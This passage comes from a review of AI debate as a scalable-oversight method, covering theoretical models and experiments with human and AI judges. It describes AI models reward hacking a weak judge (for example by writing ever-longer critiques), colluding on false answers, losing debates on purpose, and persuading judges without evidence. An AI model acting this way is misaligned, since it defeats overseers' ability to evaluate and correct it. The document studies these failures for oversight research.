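When η is much smaller than *a*, the gain is roughly η²/(2*a*). With *a* = 0.9 and η = 0.1, it is 0.006. When η is much larger than *a*, the gain is close to η, so with *a* = 0.1 and η = 0.9 it is 0.81. Young concludes that debate is hardly worthwhile in the first case and essential in the second, and that two models with identical knowledge gain nothing from it.

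### Does the gain grow without bound?

Young remarks that the gain grows without bound as the angles approach 90°. The paper's own formula contradicts this. If every principal angle is θ and *w* leans equally towards both models' directions, then η = *a* · tan(θ/2), and the gain is

Δ = *a* · (1/cos(θ/2) − 1).

| Angle between the models' knowledge | Gain, as a share of the better model's own score |
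|---|---|
| 10° | 0.4% |
| 30° | 3.5% |
| 60° | 15% |
| 90° | 41% |

The tangent of half of 90° is 1, so the gain is at most 41%. No score can exceed 1, which limits the gain at 90° to 0.29, the same as in the three-dimensional example. In this symmetric case η never exceeds *a*, so the models never reach the range where debate is supposed to be essential.

They can reach it only when their knowledge overlaps in a particular way. Suppose each model knows a single direction, the two directions are 10° apart, and *w* lies in their plane, perpendicular to the line halfway between them. Each model alone scores 0.09. Combining multiples of the two directions can produce any vector in that plane, so the joint score is 1 and the gain is 0.91. If the two directions were identical, the gain would be 0. The gain therefore doesn't always shrink as models become more alike, although Young uses the idea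 that it does to explain why similar models make poor overseers of each other.

The odd result arises because Young assumes, by definition, that debate ends at the best answer in the combined subspace. The derivation doesn't show how two debaters would reach that answer, and if their models were nearly identical, they would have to magnify a tiny difference between the models very precisely.

The judge in this model also has no uncertainty to reduce, because it scores every output perfectly. In feature debate, the debaters know the same facts, so Young's formula gives a gain of zero, yet a judge who starts out ignorant learns the truth if the debate is long enough. The formula measures how good an answer two models could produce, not whether a judge could recognize it. Young acknowledges that real judges are imperfect and calls the gain a ceiling.

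### When the wish to win prevents combination

Young also gives a small game in which pooling can fail. Two models move in turn. Each can contribute its private knowledge to a joint answer or argue only for its own position. The answer scores *R* if both contribute, *P* if neither does, and *S* if only one does, where *R* > *P* > *S*. Each model receives that score, plus a bonus λ if it argued only for its own position.

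Suppose *R* is 1, *P* is 0.7 and *S* is 0.4. If the first model contributes, the second gets 1 by contributing too and 0.4 + λ by arguing for itself, so it contributes as long as λ is below 0.6. The first model can count on getting 1 in that case, but it could get 0.7 + λ by starting a contest. It therefore contributes only if λ is below 0.3. In general, the threshold is

λ* = *R* − *P*.

When λ is between 0.3 and 0.6, the second model would return the favour, but the first never offers it.

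Under these payoffs, unlike those of an ordinary zero-sum debate, both models gain whenever the joint answer improves. The game therefore shows how much partners can compete and still cooperate, and suggests that pure opponents would have little reason to build an answer together.

### Learning what the judge accepts

The theories so far mostly assume that debaters know how the judge will react. In training, they would have to find out from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this problem with the following protocol:

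1. The debaters receive a yes/no question.
2. The *proposer* names an answer.
3. The proposer argues for it and the *responder* replies, for a fixed number of turns.
4. The judge announces a verdict, yes or no.
5. The debaters go on to the next question. Nobody tells them whether the proposer's answer was right.

The debaters have a list of candidate judges, one of whom is the real judge. Each candidate determines the right answers, because the right answer to a question is the one that a proposer can defend before that judge against every reply. A verdict rules out the candidates who would have decided differently. The candidates that remain are called the *version space*. It shrinks as the feasible set does, but it contains judges instead of worlds.

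One of the paper's constructions works as follows. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, and the proposer can cite either an inspection report or photographs. The judge is an expert on one of these sources and always reaches the right answer from it. If the proposer cites the other source, the judge believes the responder. The debaters don't know which source the judge understands or whether the bridge is safe, so there are four candidates for the true situation. In fact, the judge understands reports and the bridge is safe.

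| Proposer | Responder | Verdict | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | Report/safe, report/unsafe, photos/safe, photos/unsafe |
| "Unsafe", cites the photos | "Safe" | Safe | Report/safe, report/unsafe, photos/safe |
| "Unsafe", cites the report | "Safe" | Safe | Report/safe, photos/safe |

After two verdicts, the debaters know that the bridge is safe, though they still can't tell which source the judge understands.

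This depends on the responder objecting. If the responder had agreed with "unsafe" in the first round, the judge would have agreed too, and a proposer who sticks with whatever wins would then give the wrong answer in every round. When the proposer picks its first answer and source at random, this happens one time in four, so the average number of mistakes over *T* rounds is at least *T*/4.

Lechner and colleagues show that the usual way of scoring debaters permits such a weak responder. Even the best responder can lose every round to a proposer who is always right, so all responders are equally good if they are scored by their worst-case number of losses. They suggest counting *regret* instead, which for the responder means only the losses it could have avoided. To have no regret, the responder has to object whenever an objection could work. On average, the proposer then loses 1.5 debates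 and gives one wrong answer before it settles permanently on the right answer and source. This part of the paper supports having debaters oppose each other, because they learn from the verdicts only if one of them objects.

### How many mistakes can a judge force?

Cooperating debaters can disagree on purpose. In the bridge example, they can guess "safe" in the first round while testing the photos, and have the responder say "unsafe". If the verdict is "safe", they know the answer. Otherwise, they guess "unsafe" in the second round and test the report in the same way. The bridge is safe if that verdict is "safe", and unsafe if both verdicts are "unsafe". In every case they make at most one mistake.

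No plan could guarantee fewer, since the first guess comes before any verdict. The *debate learning dimension* of this set of judges is therefore 1. Lechner and colleagues define the dimension through a game between the debaters and their environment:

- The environment picks each question. The debaters choose an answer and a full exchange of arguments.
- The environment then picks any verdict that at least one remaining candidate would give.
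- At the end, the environment names the remaining candidate under which the debaters' answers look worst, and counts the mistakes.

The dimension is the largest number of mistakes that the environment can force on debaters who play this game as well as possible. The debaters never see the right answers, so an early answer that seemed fine can turn out to be wrong under the candidate named at the end, and it then counts as a mistake. Lechner and colleagues prove that cooperating debaters with a deterministic strategy can learn with a limited number of mistakes exactly when the dimension is finite, and that the dimension is the smallest limit they can guarantee.

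### Do opposed debaters fail to learn?

Lechner and colleagues also describe a case where, they say, cooperating debaters can learn but opposed ones cannot. For one special question, the judge gives the right answer whatever anyone argues. The rest are an endless supply of new questions whose right answer is always "no". To defend that answer, the proposer must pick one of two arguments, only one of which survives the responder's objection. Which argument survives varies from question to question without any pattern.

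Cooperating debaters answer "no" to all the new questions and make at most one mistake before learning the answer to the special one. An opposed proposer expects to lose half the debates about new questions, because it can only guess which argument will survive. Its worst-case regret over *T* rounds is therefore *T*/2, and no strategy can lower that.

However, a proposer that guesses at random whenever it hears the special question has the same worst-case regret, so it also counts as optimal. If the special question comes up in every round, this proposer is wrong half the time and never improves.

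That is a weak case against opposition. A proposer could remember the last verdict on the special question. It would then make at most one mistake on that question, with the same worst-case regret, whatever the responder said. The example shows that minimizing worst-case regret doesn't force a proposer to learn, but not that having an opponent prevents learning.

The cooperative model also assumes that the debaters already want to minimize mistakes, a goal developers could not give them by reward. Nobody in the protocol reveals the right answers, so developers could reward only the verdicts. If they rewarded both debaters whenever the proposer won, the responder in the bridge example would do best to agree with everything, and the proposer could keep winning with a false answer.

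### The cost of a few wrong verdicts

The results so far assume that the judge never gives a wrong verdict. Lechner and colleagues also allow *k* wrong verdicts and show that the damage can be much larger than *k*.

Their example repeats one yes/no question and has 4*d* possible arguments. If the right answer is "no", the judge always says no. If it is "yes", exactly one argument convinces the judge, whichever debater uses it. If the verdicts are correct, cooperating debaters can try two new arguments per round and alternate between guessing "yes" and "no". After 2*d* rounds, they have tried every argument and made at most *d* mistakes.

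Suppose the judge may miss the convincing argument up to *k* times. An argument that has failed *k* times could still be the convincing one, so the debaters have to try each one *k* + 1 times. This takes about 2*d*(*k* + 1) rounds, and both answers remain possible until the debaters have nearly finished. For any deterministic strategy, at least half of their guesses are wrong if one of the two answers is correct, so they can make at least *d*(*k* + 1) mistakes.

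| Wrong verdicts (*k*), with *d* = 50 | Rounds before the answer is settled | Mistakes that the environment can force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 600 | 300 |
| 20 | 2,100 | 1,050 |

In the last row, fewer than 1% of the verdicts are wrong, but half of the debaters' answers are.

Choosing at random doesn't remove the problem, since Lechner and colleagues prove that every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *dk*. (The constant in their proof is about twice too high, because always answering "no" until the judge says yes makes fewer mistakes on average than their lower bound, but the proportionality still holds.) They also give a method that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average for any set of judges with dimension *d*. It runs 4*k* copies of the best learner and takes their majority answer, but shows each verdict to only one copy,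 so a wrong verdict can corrupt only that copy.

In ordinary *online learning*, a program predicts an answer and then sees the right one. If *k* of the answers it sees are false, it makes about *k* mistakes, plus smaller terms of order √(*kL*) + *L*, where *L* is the number of mistakes it might make with perfect feedback, so its error rate approaches the rate of false answers. In debate, the error rate may stay well above the rate of wrong verdicts. In the example, nearly every verdict is "no" whichever answer is right, so the debaters learn almost nothing from most rounds, and a single wrong verdict can replace the only informative one.

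These results are about cooperating debaters, so cooperation doesn't protect against an unreliable judge. They also describe the worst case. Human mistakes may do less damage when they don't affect the few verdicts that matter.

### Settling the disagreement first

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* takes its method from human mediation. Two AI models, called consultants, answer a question separately. If they disagree, the protocol goes like this:

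1. Each consultant reads the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It lists every point of conflict and says which side has the stronger argument on each. The researchers call the disputed point that matters most the *crux*.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and says how confident it is.
4. The consultants repeat this until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads their final positions and decides. The judge may reject an answer that both consultants support.

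The argument for this method rests on a simple model of a weak judge. If the consultants agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer. If they still disagree, the judge picks the right one of the two remaining answers with probability *q*, which approaches 1/2 as the judge's ability approaches zero. Opposed debaters may never change sides, so the judge's accuracy in debate is roughly *q*. With disagreement resolution it is roughly

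P(both end up right) + *q* · P(they still disagree).

Suppose 60% of discussions end in agreement on the right answer, 35% in agreement on the wrong one and 5% in no agreement. A judge with *q* = 0.5 is then right 62.5% of the time with discussion and 50% with debate. A judge with *q* = 0.7 is right 63.5% of the time with discussion and 70% with debate. Under this model, stronger judges should prefer debate.

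The model treats *q* as a property of the judge and the transcript, and assumes that a very weak judge can only guess. Bisection challenges this assumption because it reduces a dispute to one step that even a weak judge can check.

The researchers also claim to prove that disagreement resolution helps weak judges if the consultants are well calibrated. In their proof, they measure calibration by comparing a consultant's belief with its own choice instead of with the truth, so a consultant that is certain of a wrong answer counts as perfectly calibrated.

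Their experiments use a better measure, the average squared gap β between the consultant's confidence in its answer and whether that answer was right (1 or 0). If the consultants are always at least 50% confident, the same reasoning shows that both end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β. This bound is above one half only if β is below 0.0625. The four consultants in the experiments had a β between 0.24 and 0.27, averaged over all their moves, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

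### What the experiments found

The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific and academic, that exactly one of two consultants had answered correctly. The consultants were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In *double consultancy*, the judge read arguments that the two consultants had written without seeing each other's.

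| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set, and in 8 of them the difference was statistically clear. But someone who always accepted the first answer from Claude or Kimi would have done slightly better overall than the judges did with disagreement resolution.

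A second test is more favourable to disagreement resolution. The researchers removed questions until each consultant was right about half the time, so that always trusting the same one would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution scored 59% and debate 42%. The discussions therefore did more than identify the stronger model.

Debate did worse than the theory predicts. A judge guessing between two answers should be right half the time, but in 7 of the 12 combinations in the main experiment, judges were right less than 50% of the time after a debate. They must have found the wrong side more convincing or sometimes chosen an answer that neither debater defended.

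The judges did little to resolve disagreements. The consultants agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge in effect delegated the decision, so we can learn little from its high accuracy about how well the exchange informed it. For the same reason, most errors came from *agreement traps*, where both consultants settle on the wrong answer. This happened on roughly a third of the questions, even though one consultant had started with the right answer each time. On the hardest set, Claude alone was right 64% of the time, but after it talked with GPT-4o, the judges reached the right answer only 38% of the time.

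The benefit also depended on the judge. For the first pair of consultants, disagreement resolution did 6.3 points better than debate when the judges were the weakest ones, but about 3 points worse when they were stronger, which fits the simple model. Other experiments address the larger question of how often people and AI models judge well after an ordinary debate.

### Shared mistakes

The disagreement resolution experiment left out every question that both consultants got wrong. On those questions, the consultants may agree from the start, which leaves the judge no disagreement to examine. On the remaining questions, at least one consultant was always correct, and *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that when AI models see each other's answers and one of them is correct, helpful changes of answer outnumber harmful ones.

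Models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Suppose two models answer yes/no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong 4% of the time, and an answer they agree on is wrong 6% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.77, they are both wrong 16% of the time, and an answer they agree on is wrong 18% of the time, so the judge learns almost nothing from the second model's agreement.

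Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

Cooperation can also introduce mistakes. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small language model exchange reasoning for three rounds and then vote. They call this debate, but the copies were cooperating. Copies adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. On up to 32.3% of the problems, the vote rejected a right answer that some copy had already found. The teams used two to three times as much text as copies that reviewed their own work alone, but were no more accurate.

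Telling models to care about accuracy may not be enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) told cooperating models that they would earn a payoff for a correct answer. The models switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

An opponent at least has a reason to look for a mistake that everyone shares, but if it holds the same false belief, it may not know the argument that would correct it. Carro and colleagues also found that models win less often when they defend a position they don't hold, so the right side could lose because neither debater believes it.

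### Collusion

Cooperating systems could also deliberately agree on a false answer. Disagreement resolution assumes that the consultants follow instructions and reason honestly. The researchers who proposed it say that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. However, the two methods give such models different incentives. In a zero-sum debate, a debater that helps its opponent's lie succeed gives up its own reward. If developers instead rewarded both consultants whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, both would gain from agreeing on whatever the judge was most likely to believe.

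Developers could try to reward the consultants for honesty, but they would first need a way to recognize it, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve. Disagreement resolution avoids this difficulty only because its researchers gave instructions to finished models and never trained them on the judge's decisions. Their results are therefore evidence about how to get advice from models that are already trying to be right, but provide little evidence about which rewards would make models honest.

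Opposed rewards don't rule out collusion either. Two copies of one model might share a goal outside the debate that outweighs winning, and one copy could then lose on purpose. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that debate's safety guarantees could fail if the debaters act as a single agent with a goal of its own. It offers mathematical conditions for ruling this out, but illustrates them only with a simple example, not with real debaters.

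## Do real judges get closer to the truth by hearing a debate?

The judge in feature debate reasons perfectly and lacks only facts. A real judge can have all the facts and still not know which answer is right, as when comparing two long proofs. Debate might help with either problem, but models in which debate shrinks the set of possible worlds cover only missing facts, because a perfect reasoner who already had all the facts would have no worlds left to rule out.

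In tests, debate has helped fairly reliably when the judge lacked facts, but much less reliably when the judge lacked ability.

### When the judge can't see the evidence

Michael and colleagues asked judges difficult questions about science-fiction stories the judges hadn't read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters, most from New York University's debate team, had the full story and could quote short passages from it. The software marked genuine quotations, so those quotations worked like the revealed features in Kovařík and Carey's model. But the debaters could also make false claims in their own words.

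In 91% of the debates, the judge began within five points of even odds. Judges then chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story on average.

When GPT-4 did the arguing, having an opponent made no clear difference to judges' accuracy. They were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 was less convincing than people when defending wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose the error. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4, but only 60% if it was a person.

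Michael and colleagues also studied the two dozen or so human debates that ended in the wrong verdict. A debate could have more than one thing wrong with it:

- In 46%, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence.
- In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument for the right answer.
- In 33%, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind.

The feature debate model assumes optimal play, which rules out the first of these problems. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the mistakes. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make debate better and consultancy worse, though they note that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

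In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were up to 88% accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended this to two more sets of questions about hidden articles, with AI judges. Every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than with neither debate nor article, but all of them did best when they could read the article. Debate therefore makes sense only as a substitute for reading evidence that is too long or too difficult for the judge.

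### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge questions, where the debaters had no facts to hide from the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate still beat consultancy, but it helped judges little compared with answering alone. GPT-3.5 improved somewhat and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

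*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when debate helps such judges. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. One AI model, the proposer, gave a solution. A copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and both then argued for their positions. A weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

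The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the fraction of a judge's "wrong" verdicts that are correct with the fraction of wrong answers the judge catches. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for right answers, so a judge who approves everything does badly. The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

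| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
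| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The small differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The two conditions always occurred together, so these five pairings can't show whether one matters more. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at finding them, but this alone didn't predict where debate would help.

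Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them. For example, a good critic might give an input on which the program fails. No information was hidden from the judge, who could have found that input alone but probably wouldn't have. This is closer to bisection than to feature debate, because the critic directs the judge to something small enough to check.

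The experiment is weaker evidence that opposing rewards help, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and both could win. It shows the value of an independent check, which might not require a contest.

### Training against a weak judge

Those experiments used models that were already trained, but debate is mainly a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward, which is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). RLAIF's main weakness is *reward hacking*, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

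In the version with debate, the same model solved the problem as Alice and criticized the solution as Bob. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. With Bob, the judge's performance stayed roughly stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. How long the accuracy lasted matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

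However, this worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In earlier runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections.

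As in the previous experiment, the judge could see the whole problem, but it lacked the skill to solve more than about two thirds of the problems on its own. The result is encouraging for debate as a training method, though we can learn little from it about ruling out worlds.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Most judges of the hidden stories had no opinion beforehand. Judges usually do have opinions on public questions, so a debate has to correct the wrong ones without weakening the right ones.

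Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged the truth of specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence level, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI systems could cite scientific sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

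*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* deliberately used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Participants first chose between two general claims, for example that humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that nobody has done so reliably. The researchers put those who chose correctly in the *grounded* group and the rest in the *erroneous* group, keeping the groups about equal in size.

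Participants then chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. In the aircraft example, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for research and concluded such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements for three rounds, and then the participants chose again. With both answers from each person, the researchers could count changes of mind in each direction.

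Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among the 80 who questioned a consultant. The erroneous group gained the most from debate, rising from 20% to 44%, while the grounded group rose from 62% to 70%.

The table combines the published figures from both studies to show how often people gave up a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

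| Study | Method | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 15% of 283 | 45% of 165 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 31% of 275 | 46% of 173 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Debate | 11% of 38 | 35% of 54 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Consultancy | 44% of 41 | 41% of 39 |

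Consultants corrected judges' mistakes about as often as debates did, but debates were better at protecting right answers. When Rahman and colleagues had a consultant argue against a judge who had started out right, the judge switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time. An opponent prevents many of these switches, much as it limited misleading selections of cells in the follow-up to the MNIST experiment.

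The evidence for a large improvement is weaker. People who read the debates about unfamiliar subjects began below 50%, so random guessing would have improved their score. They ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views but only 5 points for sceptics, and the 5-point advantage could be due to chance.

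*Humans Correct Their Judgments* also tested whether a correction carries over to a related question. Some people read a debate about one aspect of a subject and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58.4% of the time, but with only 89 people, they could also have been guessing.

These judges lacked facts, but they couldn't rule out worlds as easily as the judge in feature debate, where every argument is true. In one debate about aircraft, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while the other denied that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. The participants had agreed not to look anything up, so the judges had to decide which side to believe before they could rule anything out.

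### Why AI judges gained less than people

The same researchers gave the debates to AI judges. The table compares the human result with the AI results when the researchers told the models nothing about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
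| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma and people are statistically clear. The paper's title refers to improvement, not final accuracy. Every AI judge in the table except Gemma was far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate.

The researchers suggest that the models had less to learn because they had already learned most of the facts in training. To create judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some models to hold the false general claim. This produced wrong answers, but for a different reason than in people. A model that has learned about Concorde and is told to doubt supersonic flight still has the fact, so a debater who mentions it adds nothing new. They also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons, and the models may have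 had trouble following both instructions.

With these instructions, debate often strengthened whatever belief the researchers had assigned. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went from 91% to 93% with the true general belief and from 13% to 8% with the false one, though neither change is statistically clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4% to 20% with the false belief. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, reducing its accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. We would expect this from a judge who tends to defer to whoever is speaking.

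Differences in ability may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, while small models like Gemma may be too weak to follow the arguments. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models because developers train them to answer questions directly. None of these experiments varied ability separately from knowledge, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

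Rahman and colleagues got a better result by giving AI judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the study's human participants. After a debate, these judges were correct up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The results for AI judges in both studies therefore depend heavily on how the researchers set up the judges' beliefs.

### Does confidence track accuracy?

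If a judge has the right prior and hears facts that nobody has selected, they should be right in 80% of the cases where they are 80% sure. But debaters select facts, and the judge can then be confidently wrong, as in the lamp and painting examples.

Michael and colleagues had judges report a probability after every round. They scored the final report by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have done better on average by saying 50% at the start. The penalty for length accounts for only about 0.2 of their 1.24 loss. The consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, and if they had always given their chosen answer 74%, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. They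 scored much lower because they were too sure of their wrong answers.

Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure, the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

Even after debates, the most confident judges were overconfident. When Michael and colleagues' judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, people who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which they did for only 28% of judgements. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

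After a debate, confidence can often help sort better verdicts from worse ones, but nobody should take it at face value. Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly. When groups of people discussed a debate they had just read, their confidence rose from 66 to 71 and their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

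Voting worked better than discussion. The researchers grouped individual answers in threes, and the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65%, which suggests that confident judges are somewhat more likely to be right, although the gain over simple voting is small.

### Persuasion without evidence

In feature debate, the judge's belief changes only when a fact rules something out, but in real debates it can also change because someone argued well. This effect can be large, as the consultancies show. People changed their answers more often in consultancies than in debates but didn't become more accurate.

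Rahman and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which language models were highly persuasive in one-to-one conversations, especially when they tailored their arguments to the other person's background. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites research in which larger and more capable Claude models were more persuasive. Tailoring an argument can make it more convincing whether or not it is true, so persuading someone this way is weak evidence of being right.

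This makes some earlier results harder to rely on. Judges in 2023 easily detected GPT-4's lies, but they might not detect a current system's. Michael and colleagues warned that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that a stronger system would find. But the honest debater would also be more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debaters were generally more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate. Nobody knows whether this would hold for debaters more persuasive than any person.

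To show that debate informs judges and doesn't just change their minds, an experiment has to count changes towards the truth separately from changes away from it, as the studies of judges with prior opinions did.

### Do more rounds help?

In the models, an extra round doesn't always help. A debate that stops too early can leave the judge worse off than no debate at all, as in the painting example.

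Experiments with finished models have found that the length of a debate has little effect. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one, and they say that Khan and colleagues had a similar result in debates about stories hidden from the judge. In the pairings where debate helped in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

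A single decisive argument could explain this. If the critic begins by showing an input that makes the program fail, the judge doesn't need a second round. The lamp with ten switches is different, because no single fact settles the question. The researchers didn't know how many facts a judge would need in any of these experiments, so the results don't test the models' prediction about length. The MNIST experiment came closer to testing it, and its judge was somewhat more accurate in debates with six pixels than in debates with four.

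Two findings suggest that more rounds can help. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges who made mistakes in debates had often stopped after one round, though this doesn't prove that continuing would have prevented the mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge in the 2026 training experiments, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made up for the weaker judge. Extra rounds may therefore matter more in training, where debaters can learn to use them.

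We know even less about how a judge's belief changes from one round to the next. Most of these studies measured it only before and after the debate, or only after. Michael and colleagues recorded it every round and used the growth in the probability of the right answer to measure how much information the judge gained. On average, the judge gained 0.09 bits per round in human debates and 0.01 in human consultancies. But we can't tell from an average whether some judges swung back and forth, as in the lamp debate, or whether those judges were more likely to be wrong.

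*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tracked the debaters' confidence during 240 debates. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately bet on their own chances of winning, while the AI judges gave only a final verdict. The same method would work for tracking the judges' confidence.

### Does the order of speaking reveal trouble?

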